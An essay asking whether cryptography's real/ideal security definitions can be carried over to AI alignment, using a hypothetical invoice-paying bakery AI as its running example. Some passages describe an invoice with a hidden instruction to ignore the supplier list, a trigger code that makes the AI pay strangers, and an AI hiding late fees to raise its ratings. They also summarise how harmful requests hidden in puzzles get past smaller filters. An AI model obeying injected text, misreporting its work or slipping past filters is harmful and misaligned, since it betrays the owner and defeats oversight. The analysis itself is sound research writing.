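# The missing ideal specification: can cryptographic definitions be carried over to AI alignment?

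## How does cryptography define security by comparison with an ideal?

Cryptography is the study of how people can communicate and compute together when an eavesdropper or one of the parties may be hostile. Cryptographers try to prove that their schemes are secure, which requires an exact definition of "secure". *A Course in Theory of Cryptography* (Garg, 2024) divides the work into two steps, first defining the security property formally, then building something and proving that it has the property. A common way to define security is to describe an imaginary system that does the job perfectly, and to call a real system secure if nobody can tell the two apart.

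AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves or affects would want. A proof of alignment modeled on cryptography would need an *ideal specification*, a description of what a perfectly behaving system would do that is precise enough to compare a real system against. People disagree about whether anyone can write one, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what cryptographers write down and how they use it in their proofs.

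Cryptography can define security by comparing a real system with an imaginary one. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the technique, explains why a simpler definition fails. Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext that only the holder of a key can read. We can't define it as secure only if someone who sees the ciphertext can output no information about the message, because an eavesdropper may already know, for example, that the message is in English. She could then output that fact however good the encryption was. Lindell instead compares two eavesdroppers, one who sees the ciphertext and one who sees nothing. If the second can output the same information nearly as often as the first, the ciphertext revealed nothing about the message. The second eavesdropper is in the imaginary system, which is secure by definition because she receives nothing.

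### A secure channel, real and ideal

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message over a network that an attacker watches. Cryptographers write the ideal as an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary trusted party that does exactly what the protocol should achieve. (A protocol is the set of programs that the parties really run.) Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, gives one for this task. Leaving out session numbers and the rules for what happens when the attacker takes over Alice or Bob, it comes to this:

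1. Alice hands the functionality a message *m*, addressed to Bob.
2. The functionality tells the attacker that Alice has sent Bob a message, and how long the message is.
3. When the attacker gives the word, the functionality hands *m* to Bob.

The second and third lines contain concessions to the attacker. In the second, Canetti has the functionality give the attacker *l*(*m*), where *l* is whatever function of the message the designer is prepared to leak. Usually *l*(*m*) is the message's length, because ciphertexts tend to reveal it. If *l*(*m*) is the whole message, the same three lines describe a channel that guarantees who sent what but keeps nothing secret. The third line lets the attacker delay delivery, as someone who controls a real network can. The "ideal" is therefore the most security the designer means to claim, even if one could wish for a better channel.

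No trusted party exists in the real setting, so Alice and Bob run a protocol. In Canetti's protocol, Bob generates a pair of keys and sends Alice the public one. Alice encrypts *m* with it and sends back the ciphertext, which Bob decrypts with the key he kept. They use each pair of keys for only one message and send everything over a channel that already guarantees who sent what. The attacker sees a public key and a ciphertext, while the attacker in the ideal setting sees only a number, so the two settings look very different.

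The *simulator* closes this gap. It is an algorithm that takes the attacker's place in the ideal setting and must reproduce there whatever the attacker could see or cause in the real one. An observer, which Canetti calls the environment, tests whether it succeeds. The observer represents everything outside the protocol, including users, other programs, and simultaneous attacks. It chooses Alice's message, receives Bob's output, exchanges messages freely with the attacker (or the simulator), and finally outputs "real" or "ideal".

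A protocol is secure, on this definition, if for every attacker on the real protocol there is a simulator such that every efficient observer answers "real" with almost the same probability in the two settings. Write π for the protocol, F for the ideal functionality, A for the attacker, S for the simulator, E for the observer, and *n* for the security parameter, a number that the designer can raise to get more security, for instance by using longer keys. Then:

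∀A ∃S ∀E: | Pr[E answers "real" when facing π and A] − Pr[E answers "real" when facing F and S] | ≤ µ(*n*), for some negligible µ.

This is a *real/ideal definition*, and the order of its parts matters.

"For every A" covers any efficient program an attacker might use, not just a list of known attacks. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. Some schemes are secure even without that limit. The one-time pad, which combines each message with a random key of the same length, holds against attackers with unlimited time, but Garg notes that the size of its keys makes it of little practical use.

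The most important part of the definition is "there is an S." The simulator S may depend on the attacker A, and it typically runs A's program as a subroutine. If S exists, then someone in the ideal setting, who learns only the message's length and can only delay it, could do any harm that A does to the real protocol. So if the ideal setting rules out a certain harm, the real protocol does too.

"For every E" comes after the simulator, so the same simulator must work for every observer, including one who picked Alice's message and therefore knows what the ciphertext should contain.

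A quantity is *negligible* if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below one over every polynomial in *n*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but *n*⁻³ is not. Cryptographers allow a negligible difference rather than requiring exactly zero, because an attacker can always guess a key and will occasionally be right.

This tolerance is usually harmless, but it can cause problems when someone multiplies the small probability by a stake. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose players rely on cryptographic protocols. It compares a payoff of 1 with negligible probability ε, and 0 otherwise, to a loss of 1 with the same probability. No efficient observer can tell these two gambles apart, yet one has a positive expected value and the other a negative one. Game theorists reason from expected values, so an equilibrium in the ideal game can stop being one when real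 cryptography replaces ideal cryptography. The paper restores the link by proposing a different notion of equilibrium that ignores events of negligible probability. A real/ideal proof carries over to the real system only the properties that an efficient observer could notice, and an average dominated by very rare, very large outcomes may not be one of them.

The simulator for the secure channel is short. It receives notice from the functionality that Alice has sent a message of, say, 500 characters. It then generates a pair of keys, encrypts 500 zeros, and gives the attacker's program the public key and the ciphertext. When the attacker lets the ciphertext through, the simulator signals the functionality to deliver Alice's message. Bob receives the true message in both settings, and the only difference is that the attacker has seen an encryption of zeros instead of an encryption of *m*. An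 observer who could detect this difference would amount to a program for telling the two encryptions apart, so no such observer can exist if the encryption scheme makes such a program impossible. Lindell describes this as the normal course of a simulation proof, which gives the attacker garbage that looks right and then shows that anybody who notices has broken the assumption on which the scheme rests. Canetti states the result for the channel under three conditions: the encryption is semantically secure (a notion explained below), the messages are authenticated, and the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts.

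An encryption scheme that leaks the first letter of each message fails this definition. Suppose an observer tosses a coin to choose between a message beginning with A and an equally long one beginning with B, asks the attacker which it was, and answers "real" if the attacker is right. With the real protocol the attacker is always right, but a simulator is right only half the time because it knows only the message's length. The probability that the observer answers "real" therefore differs by ½ between the two cases, however large *n* becomes, so no simulator can satisfy the definition.

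### Flipping a coin at a distance

Alice and Bob, in different cities, want to settle something by tossing a coin, and neither trusts the other. The ideal functionality takes two lines:

1. Choose a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each.
2. Send *b* to Alice and to Bob.

To do without the trusted party, they might each pick a random bit and take the exclusive-or of the two, *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. As long as one of the bits is random and independent of the other, so is the result. But one of them has to announce a bit first, and the other can then choose the outcome.

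Manuel Blum's protocol gets round this with a *commitment*, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The recipient of a commitment cannot tell what is inside (it is hiding), and the sender cannot change the contents afterwards (it is binding). The protocol, as Lindell presents it, runs as follows:

1. Alice picks a random bit *b*₁ and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. Bob picks a random bit *b*₂ and sends it to Alice in the open. If he sends nothing valid, Alice treats his bit as 0.
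3. Alice opens her commitment, and her result is *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂.
4. Bob checks that the opening fits the commitment he received. If it does, his result is *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂ as well. If it does not, he records a failure.

Bob has to send *b*₂ without knowing *b*₁, and by the time Alice learns *b*₂ she can no longer change *b*₁. This is the whole intuition, but the proof is much longer. Lindell remarks on how surprising this is, and recalls having to read an early version several times before he saw why the complications were necessary.

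Suppose Bob is dishonest. The simulator gets the coin from the trusted party, say 1. It must then produce a run of the protocol with Bob's program that also gives 1. It picks a random *b*₁, sends a commitment to it, and receives *b*₂. If the two bits give 1, it opens the commitment. If they give 0, it restarts Bob's program and tries again with a new random bit. Since the commitment hides *b*₁, Bob's reply is almost independent of it, so each attempt succeeds with probability very close to ½. The chance that *n* attempts in a row fail is below (2/3)ⁿ once *n* is large enough, and (2/3)¹⁰⁰ is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

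The simulator can force the coin to land on either side by restarting its opponent at will, which no real player can do.

A dishonest Alice can still refuse to open her commitment if she dislikes the result, which she learns before Bob does. The proof still holds because the ideal setting Lindell uses also allows this. The trusted party sends the result to the dishonest party first, and she may then tell it to send Bob nothing. Lindell allows this because two-party protocols cannot, in general, prevent it. The simulator must therefore make Alice quit in the same cases as she would in reality. It finds these cases by running her program once with *b*₂ = 0 and once with *b*₂ = 1 and checking when she opens the commitment. If Alice opens it only when the coin comes up 1, then in both the real and ideal settings Bob gets a 1 half the time and a failure the other half.

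So the theorem holds even though Alice can still quit when she sees that she has lost the toss. Someone who read only that the protocol "securely computes" a coin toss would expect it to prevent this, and would have to look up the ideal to find out what the theorem guarantees.

Unlike the coin toss, most joint computations have inputs. For these, the trusted party is also useful because a single comparison with the ideal replaces a list of properties. Lindell mentions privacy, correctness and independence of inputs. Independence matters in a sealed-bid auction, where no bidder should be able to bid exactly one dollar more than a rival's secret bid. Correctness is awkward to define directly because a dishonest party may feed the protocol an input other than its true one, which makes it unclear which input the output should be correct for. A definition could require only that *some* input exists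 for which the honest party's output is correct, but perhaps nobody could find that input in practice, or could find it only by already knowing the honest party's input. In the ideal setting, the dishonest party has to give the trusted party an actual input, and the output is correct for that input.

### From encryption to universal composability

Cryptographers arrived at this general form over some sixteen years. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali took the first step in a paper on probabilistic encryption, published in 1984, with the notion of *semantic security*. For every efficient attacker A who sees a ciphertext and tries to compute something about the message, there must be another, A′, who does about as well without the ciphertext. In the version that Lindell gives, with X for the message, E(X) for its encryption, *h*(X) for anything the attacker has learned about the message from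 elsewhere, and *f*(X) for what he would like to know, the requirement is that for every polynomial *p* and all large enough *n*

Pr[A(E(X), |X|, *h*(X)) = *f*(X)] < Pr[A′(|X|, *h*(X)) = *f*(X)] + 1/*p*(*n*).

A′ is in the position of the eavesdropper who sees nothing, even though the definition contains no trusted party and doesn't use the word "simulator". We build A′ by running A on an encryption of zeros.

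Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff applied the same idea to proofs, in work published in its journal version in 1989. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true, for instance that a certain Sudoku has a solution, and conveys nothing else. Formally, "nothing else" means that the verifier could have produced, without the prover, a transcript that no efficient observer can tell from the real conversation. Lindell points out that the negligible function µ must be the same for every statement. If each statement could have its own µ, a simulator could fail whenever *n* was small compared with 2 to the power of the statement's length, and find the secret by brute force whenever *n* was larger. Every statement of the relevant class would then have a "zero-knowledge" proof, which would make the definition trivial.

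Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson moved to arbitrary joint computations in 1987. They proposed judging a protocol by comparing it with a process in which everyone gives their inputs to a trusted party, who computes the answers and hands them back. Canetti traces his own approach to that paper and treats the ideal process as a "formal specification" of what the task requires, though he adds that the three proposed the idea very informally. By his account, Goldwasser and Leonid Levin developed the first rigorous general framework in 1990, and Donald Beaver was the first to directly formalize the comparison with an ideal process.

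These early definitions considered a protocol running on its own. Canetti reports that some natural protocols satisfy such a definition but become insecure when two copies run at the same time under a coordinated attack. *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000) introduced his remedy, *universal composability*. It offered one framework for signatures, encryption, key exchange, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and more, with guarantees that hold when any other protocols run alongside. The main change is that the observer may now talk with the attacker throughout the run, not only before and after it. The simulator therefore cannot restart the observer or take back anything it has already told it. This rules out the restarting trick that works for Blum's coin toss, so proofs in this framework need other techniques.

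In return, the designer gets a theorem about substitution. Suppose she designs a voting system assuming a perfect secure channel, meaning the three-line functionality above, and proves the system secure under that assumption. If a real protocol realizes the functionality in Canetti's sense, she can replace the functionality with the protocol and the whole system stays secure, whatever else is running on the network. She doesn't have to analyze the encryption again, which gives people who build large systems a strong reason to put in the work of writing an ideal functionality.

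### Security games

Many cryptographic definitions use a *security game* between an attacker and a referee instead of an ideal functionality. The definition specifies how the attacker can win, and a scheme counts as secure if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than by chance. In the game for digital signatures, a standard example, the attacker may request signatures on as many messages as he likes, and he wins if he then produces a valid signature on a message he never asked to have signed.

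A game needs no simulator and is often easier to work with, but its winning condition must be written carefully. Garg goes through the definition of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. The referee picks a random string *x* of *n* bits and gives the attacker *f*(*x*). The attacker wins by naming any string that *f* maps to the same value, and *f* is one-way if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. Requiring that probability to be exactly zero would rule out every function, because an attacker who always gives the same fixed answer wins with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. The definition must also allow the attacker enough time to write an answer. An efficient attacker runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. Suppose *f* maps *x* to its length, *n*. Anyone can invert *f* by writing down any string of *n* bits. But *n* takes only about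 log *n* digits to write, and an attacker whose time is polynomial in log *n* cannot write an *n*-bit answer, so this trivially invertible function would count as one-way. The definition therefore also gives the attacker a string of *n* ones, which makes the input long enough to allow time for an answer.

A winning condition also does not guarantee that a scheme stays secure when it is used as part of something larger. Garg uses a one-way function *g* to build *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂), which outputs a block of zeros followed by *g*(*x*₁). This *f* is one-way because inverting it requires inverting *g*. But when *f* is applied twice, the second application always feeds the block of zeros to *g*, so the final output is the same for every input and any guess inverts it.

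For encryption, the game and the comparison with an ideal are equivalent definitions of security. In the game, the attacker names two messages of equal length, the referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which one. A scheme has *indistinguishable encryptions* if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing, which succeeds with probability ½.

A scheme that passes this test is semantically secure, because A′ can do almost as well as A by encrypting a string of zeros as long as the message and running A on the result. If A computed *f*(X) noticeably more often from the true ciphertext than from the encrypted zeros, it could be used to tell the two ciphertexts apart, and the scheme would fail the test.

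The converse also holds. Suppose some attacker can tell encryptions of *m*₀ from encryptions of *m*₁, answering "*m*₁" with probability *q*₁ when the message is *m*₁ and *q*₀ when it is *m*₀. Let a fair coin decide which of the two is the message X, and let *f*(X) be which message was chosen. With the ciphertext, the attacker computes *f*(X) with probability ½ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)/2. Without it, no algorithm can do better than ½, since the messages have the same length. The difference is not negligible, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

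The equivalence shows that an attacker who cannot win the game also cannot learn from the ciphertext whether the message contains a certain name, or whether it is a yes or a no. This is useful because the game alone, a contest over two messages, seems to have little to do with such worries. The theorem covers only encryption, so someone would have to prove the corresponding result separately for any other task.

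### What someone has to write first

Both styles of definition require someone to specify what counts as secure before a proof can begin. The real/ideal formula applies equally to coin tosses, auctions and secure channels, but it provides no way to choose the ideal functionality F. A security game likewise needs someone to choose its winning condition. A proof can be valid even if the chosen F is wrong.

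It can be quite feasible to write an ideal specification for an AI system. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) applies Canetti's framework to AI agents that exchange messages while working on tasks for their users. Each user sets a policy that limits which other agents an agent may contact or hear from, how many sessions it may open or accept, how many messages it may send in a session, and how long it may stay active. The paper formally models communication that obeys such policies and proves that its protocols realize the model. Part of the motivation is the worry that an autonomous agent may act against its user's interests, and capping its contacts and messages does limit the damage it can do. The caps are easy to put in an ideal specification because they consist of lists and numbers. But an agent that stays within them and sends only harmful messages still complies fully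 with the policy, and the proof does not require a definition of what it would mean for the agent to serve its user well.

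## Why might alignment lack an ideal to compare with?

Some cryptographers hope to prove more about AI systems than that they keep to a list of contacts. In spring 2026, Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security some forty years earlier, taught a course on the subject with Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The course description, MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), describes cryptography as "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms". The course applies this playbook to machine learning and includes two lectures on alignment.

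### The case for importing the method

In their opening lecture slides, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) describe the cryptographic method in five steps: define the task, model the adversary, define what makes a solution secure, build one, and prove that it is secure if some stated assumption holds. They propose following the same steps for machine learning, but defining a "trustworthy solution" instead of a secure one.

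The guarantee is attractive partly because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Alignment research has few guarantees of this kind. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, spent two years on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk to a workshop of the UK government's AI safety institute, he says the field's recent progress has come almost entirely from trying things and seeing what works. The fear, he says, is that ideas with only empirical support will stop working when people face a superintelligence.

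Failures are also informative under this recipe. If someone breaks a scheme whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, they learn something new about factoring. The slides quote Silvio Micali: "Either way, science wins." If cryptographers instead prove that no solution can exist, they can weaken the definition, restrict the adversary, or look for a different assumption. For coin tossing, they weakened the definition by letting the dishonest party in the ideal setting quit after seeing the result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar case for defining the security of language models through games.

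The hard step for alignment is the definition. On their slide about the alignment problem, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list formalizing "doing what humans want" as a difficulty. They add that the formalization has to stay valid when a system optimizes for it and as systems become more capable.

The same gap appears elsewhere in their lecture. A company could prove cryptographically that it ran a certain training program on certain data. The lecturers point out that this would not show the resulting model to be accurate, fair or aligned, and ask, "What are you verifying?" They also describe models that supply a proof with each answer for a separate program to check. That program must reject wrong answers to any question, so someone has to define a wrong answer, and the lecturers note that the definition may change from field to field. A mathematician can write such a checker for theorems,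 but nobody has written one for what humans want.

### Who says the ideal is missing

Aaronson came to the difficulty through interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a colorblind man holds a red ball and a green ball, and a friend tells him that they differ in color. The man tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them behind his back, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that this general kind of questioning can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

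Alignment researchers would like people to be able to question a superhuman AI in a similar way, for instance by having two AIs debate each other. Aaronson points out that theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only when there is a mathematical statement to verify. The colorblind man can design a test because the claim "the balls differ in color" is definite enough. Aaronson asks how one would formalize the claim that an AI will be nice and do what he wants. He suggests this might be "90% of the problem", though he still hopes the approach will lead somewhere.

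Aaronson had been blunter when Green asked him, in *Scott Aaronson*, an episode of the podcast *Hidden Layers*, whether alignment could have a mathematical definition at all. He was skeptical. He said that alignment means AI does things in the world that are good for humans, which seems to include all of moral philosophy, economics and politics as special cases. Nobody has formalized what it means for a world without AI to be good, so he saw even less chance of doing it for a world that AI has transformed. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves that can show them they are wrong. Alignment had gone decades without either. He thought that by 2023 systems such as GPT were supplying data, but that there was still no theory.

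Goldwasser made a similar remark in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). She had first wanted to use cryptographic tools to stop models from generating bad information, which raised the question of how to define "bad". She had read that alignment means agreement with human values, but told the magazine she didn't know what this meant because those values seemed to her "a moving target".

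Both of them are still trying to bring theory of this kind to AI, so it would be wrong to call them opponents of the project. A full argument against it has to claim more than they do. It might run as follows:

1. A proof of security needs a definition that someone has written beforehand, whether an ideal functionality or the winning condition of a game.
2. In cryptography, writing the definition is the easy part. Three lines are enough for a secure channel.
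3. A definition of alignment would have to specify what an AI does if it acts as the people it serves or affects would want, including in situations that nobody has foreseen.
4. Nobody knows how to specify this precisely enough to compare a system with it, and finding out is most of the alignment problem.
5. Therefore cryptography's method cannot be carried over to alignment, because it can start only when the hardest part of the work is over.

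The need for a prior definition is hard to dispute, and it extends beyond cryptography. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the research organization FAR.AI's website, describes a plan in which powerful AI would write programs along with proofs that they are safe. The human's part is to "write a spec for what you want your AI tool to obey".

The claim that cryptography's ideals were easy to define matters because it makes AI look different. If cryptographers had also needed decades to write their ideals, alignment's lack of one might only show that the field is young. The third premise depends on how much one wants to prove. Showing only that an AI keeps a secret doesn't require specifying everything else it should do.

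The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Without it, the other premises only describe a definition that somebody ought to write. Premise 4 also combines a report that nobody has written the definition so far with an estimate of how much of the problem its absence accounts for. That estimate, Aaronson's 90%, is a figure of speech that he offered as a question. The word "cannot" in the conclusion requires a reason to think that the definition will stay unwritten. Goldwasser's moving target might be such a reason.

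### An AI that pays invoices

Consider an AI system that pays the invoices of a small bakery. It reads the invoices that arrive by email, and it can send money from the bakery's bank account. The owner wants it to pay only her regular suppliers, and an ideal functionality for this is short:

1. The owner gives the functionality a list of suppliers, with each one's bank account and the most it may receive in a month.
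2. When an invoice arrives, the functionality pays it if the account is on the list and the payment stays within the limit.
3. Otherwise it pays nothing and forwards the invoice to the owner.

The observer in this case sends invoices and watches the bank account. Suppose she sends an invoice from a stranger, with a hidden sentence telling the AI to ignore the supplier list, and the AI pays it one time in ten. If she answers "real" whenever the stranger gets paid, she gives that answer with probability 0.1 when facing the real AI and 0 when facing the ideal. No simulator can remove this difference, because the functionality never pays an account that isn't on the list, so the AI fails the definition, as it should.

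Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write a definition of this kind for AI agents in general. Their ideal functionality receives the trusted instructions and only the permitted part of any incoming document, so it never sees a forbidden command. A predicate, which they call Bad, is 1 if the agent's output breaks the policy, for instance by choosing an action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Let O be a document that an attacker has prepared and O₀ a harmless document with the same permitted content. The agent passes, with tolerance ε, if for every efficient attacker

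| Pr[Bad(output) = 1 when the agent reads O] − Pr[Bad(output) = 1 when it reads O₀] | ≤ ε.

This works well for the bakery's supplier list, since a program can easily check whether a payment went to a listed account. In their experiments, Alpay and Alpay use a simpler predicate that looks for exact strings in the output, and they acknowledge that it misses any harmful action nobody marked in advance.

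Now suppose that a flood closes the bakery for a month while the owner is in the hospital and out of reach. The bank account holds enough for the wages or for the flour mill's latest invoice, but not for both. The mill is on the list and the amount is within the limit, so the functionality pays, and the staff go without wages. The owner would probably have wanted the staff paid first. But perhaps she wouldn't, if the mill was about to go bankrupt and she had no other source of flour, or if her insurer was going to cover the wages in a few days. An ideal that handled such cases would need another line, which overrides the others:

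4. In a situation the owner did not foresee, do what she would want.

A sensible bookkeeper could follow this instruction, but it is not a step in a program. The probability that the observer answers "real" when she faces the functionality depends on what the functionality does in the flood. Line 4 doesn't determine whether it pays the mill, so this probability is undefined, and a real/ideal proof has nothing to compare the actual system with. Nobody can build a simulator either, because a simulator has to work with whatever the functionality does. The statement "the AI is indistinguishable from the ideal" is therefore neither true nor false.

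The owner could replace line 4 with more rules, such as one that puts wages before suppliers, but she can't write a rule for a situation she hasn't thought of. She could also have the functionality ask her whenever no rule applies. This would be precise, and many firms might be happy with it. In the flood, however, a rule applies but gives the wrong answer, so the functionality wouldn't ask. If it asked about every invoice, it would save her no work. And while she is in the hospital, waiting for her reply is also a decision, and it could lose her the mill.

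Each of these repairs produces an ideal functionality that a cryptographer could use in a proof. The proof would show that the AI behaves like this ideal functionality, but the owner may not want an AI that behaves that way.

### What would fill the gap

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to estimate how often an AI model would behave catastrophically by analyzing the model's internals, without waiting until it does, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what this plan needs, in the view of one ARC researcher. Most of the ingredients concern the estimation, but another is the missing piece, which he calls "something to align to". He means a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are.

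We can call this function U. Given U and some way of predicting what each payment would lead to, line 4 becomes a program step that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of U(the outcome of *a*). The flood needs no special treatment, because U gives one number to a world where the staff are paid but the mill closes and another to a world where the mill survives but the staff miss a month's pay, and the functionality compares the two numbers.

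The researcher allows the function to be slow and impractical. Even if it took a thousand years to score one outcome, it would still define "good", and people could then look for a faster approximation and argue about how closely it matched the original.

ARC doesn't have such a function. The researcher writes that he and his colleagues have spent very little time on the question recently, and he considers it the most neglected part of their agenda. He says people have struggled for a very long time with the fact that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. He expects an AI will have to leave hard questions to the user's future self, or to its best guess about an idealized version of that self.

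He also describes a problem with basing the function on people's judgments. An AI can earn a good rating by making the world better or by making the user believe that it is better, and he regards separating the two as a real technical problem. Suppose the bakery uses the owner's monthly rating of the AI as U. An AI that leaves late fees out of its monthly summary will then score higher than one that reports them. The ratings might be a fair guide to the quality of the work as long as nothing is trying hard to raise them. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have this kind of failure in mind when they ask for a formalization that stays stable under optimization.

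ARC's plan counts somewhat against the last step of the argument, that the work can start only when the ideal exists. The researcher suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model toward whichever target people choose. Much of the tooling could therefore be built before the ideal exists. But without the function, nobody could say that a model trained with these tools was aligned.

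### Four complaints and a test

People who say that alignment has no usable ideal may mean that nobody has stated one, that people dispute what it is, that no system can achieve it, or that nobody can check whether a system has achieved it. Only the first two problems leave a gap in the specification, since the last two presuppose an ideal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a test that helps to tell these apart. In a post on its approach to research, it asks how you would program a computer the size of Jupiter to reach a given goal. For chess, there has been an answer since 1950, when Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly by searching through the possible continuations of the game. A computer did not beat the world champion until nearly half a century later, because people still had to find a practical method for a problem they already knew how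 to solve in principle. MIRI separates such problems from those that nobody could solve even by brute force, and it chose to work on the latter.

We can test whether a specification is missing by asking whether someone could write the ideal functionality as a program with unlimited running time and all the relevant facts.

An ideal may be precise even if nobody can check whether a system meets it. For example, the requirement that no input should make a certain neural network output 1 is precise, and an unlimited computer could check it by trying every input. For a real computer the question is NP-hard, as Aaronson notes, which means that no efficient method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. He also describes a more familiar worry. Any model that a reputable company releases will have claimed in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest, but the tests don't show whether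 it will keep acting that way afterwards. The bakery's AI might keep to the supplier list in a thousand trials, then pay a stranger the first time an invoice contains a certain code. The owner knows exactly what she wanted the AI to do in that case, but she couldn't tell beforehand that it wouldn't do it.

Some theorems support the complaint that no system can achieve the ideal. Companies often place a filter in front of a language model to block forbidden requests, and the filter has to be smaller and faster than the model. Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by hiding a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Quanta Magazine reports that any filter with fewer computing resources than the model it protects will have this weakness. The argument seems to work whichever requests are forbidden, so Goldwasser could prove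 a result about alignment without first answering her own question about what counts as bad.

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives a limit differently, by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. The US standards agency NIST summarizes the finding as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive attack. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. He has to take the division between acceptable and undesirable as given, because an impossibility proof needs a a definite statement of what is impossible. For the bakery, "never pay a forged invoice" is an ideal of this sort. A trusted party who knew where each invoice came from could easily follow it, but no real system could if the forgery were good enough.

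When people disagree about the ideal, the test gives too many answers. Suppose the owner, the staff and the mill each propose a rule for months when money is short. The owner would pay whichever bill carries the highest late fee, the staff would pay wages first, and the mill would pay the creditor closest to bankruptcy. Each rule could be written as a short program, and a cryptographer could in principle prove that an AI follows it. The proof wouldn't persuade the other two parties that the AI was aligned. Someone has to choose among the rules or find a way to combine them, and cryptography doesn't help with that. Goldwasser's remark about a moving target applies here, because when values change over time, someone has to choose whose values count and as of when. Part of Aaronson's answer on the podcast also applies. Economists have written formal measures of how well off a society is, but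 they don't agree on which one to use.

An unstated ideal is the only one of the four that fails the test outright, and a goal can fail it even when it is easy to put into words. MIRI's example is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The known brute-force method searches all programs for those that could have produced the computer's observations, then uses them to predict what will happen next. This works if the goal is a score that arrives from outside and that nobody can tamper with. But the programs are opaque. They predict what the computer's sensors will report, and no part of them is labeled "carbon", so there is no obvious way to count the diamonds. The goal "do what the owner would want" has this problem as well as the moral ones.

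MIRI wrote this before language models could discuss the bakery's flood sensibly. Line 4 could now be written as a program that describes the situation to a language model, asks what the owner would want, and follows the answer. That functionality is precise and passes the test, but it makes the model's answer correct by definition. An AI that ran on the same model would therefore match the ideal perfectly even when a fraudster had talked it into emptying the account.

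## Were cryptography's own ideals easy to state?

Cryptographers' own accounts suggest that ideals are hard to get right, even short ones like the secure channel, which takes three lines, and the coin toss, which takes two. Looking back on about fifteen years of writing definitions, Rogaway (2004) suggests in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that first attempts usually contain poor choices, unexpected consequences or outright bugs.

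Rogaway's examples include a definition that he and Mihir Bellare published in 1995, for protocols that give two parties a fresh secret key for each conversation. In their game, an attacker may read, alter and replay messages, and may steal the keys of some conversations. The attacker then picks another conversation and tries to tell its key from a random string. The definition made this test the attacker's last move, which seemed harmless. Charles Rackoff soon showed by example that a key could pass the test and still be unsafe for some uses. Letting the attacker continue after the test solved the problem. Rogaway regretted another choice in the same paper almost immediately, and other researchers were still criticizing that choice about nine years later.

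Sometimes nobody noticed that a definition was missing. For decades engineers had combined encryption, which hides a message, with authentication codes, which show whether anyone has altered it. Each part had its own definition, and people assumed that using both would provide both protections. But some ways of combining them fail, and until about 2000 nobody had defined what the combination should do. When the US National Security Agency later released a combined scheme, Rogaway and another team each broke it in less than a day. Rogaway credits the definition, since anyone who understood it could see that the agency's scheme wouldn't work.

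### Encryption and the attacker who can ask for decryptions

Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security, which first appeared in 1982, protects against an eavesdropper who sees ciphertexts. If the encryption key is public, she can also encrypt any messages she likes, so cryptographers call this security against chosen-plaintext attack. Real attackers can often also send the recipient ciphertexts of their own and watch the reaction, which may be only an error message.

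Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme is semantically secure, but an eavesdropper can still learn a message if she can find out what a related ciphertext decrypts to. The scheme encrypts each bit separately, and anyone can flip an encrypted bit by multiplying the ciphertext by a number in the public key. Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted yes-or-no answer. She flips the bit, sends the result to the recipient as her own message, and finds out what it decrypted to. The original answer was the opposite. Semantic security doesn't rule out this attack because it only covers what she can learn from the ciphertext alone.

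The stronger definition, set out in *On Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols* (Patil, 2005), adds access to decryption to the two-message game for encryption. The attacker still has to guess the contents of one ciphertext, called the challenge, but the referee decrypts any other ciphertexts the attacker sends, both before and after handing over the challenge.

The referee won't decrypt the challenge itself, because then the attacker could just ask for the answer and no scheme could pass. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails even with this restriction. The attacker flips one encrypted bit of the challenge, which makes it a different ciphertext, has the referee decrypt it, and flips that bit back in the result.

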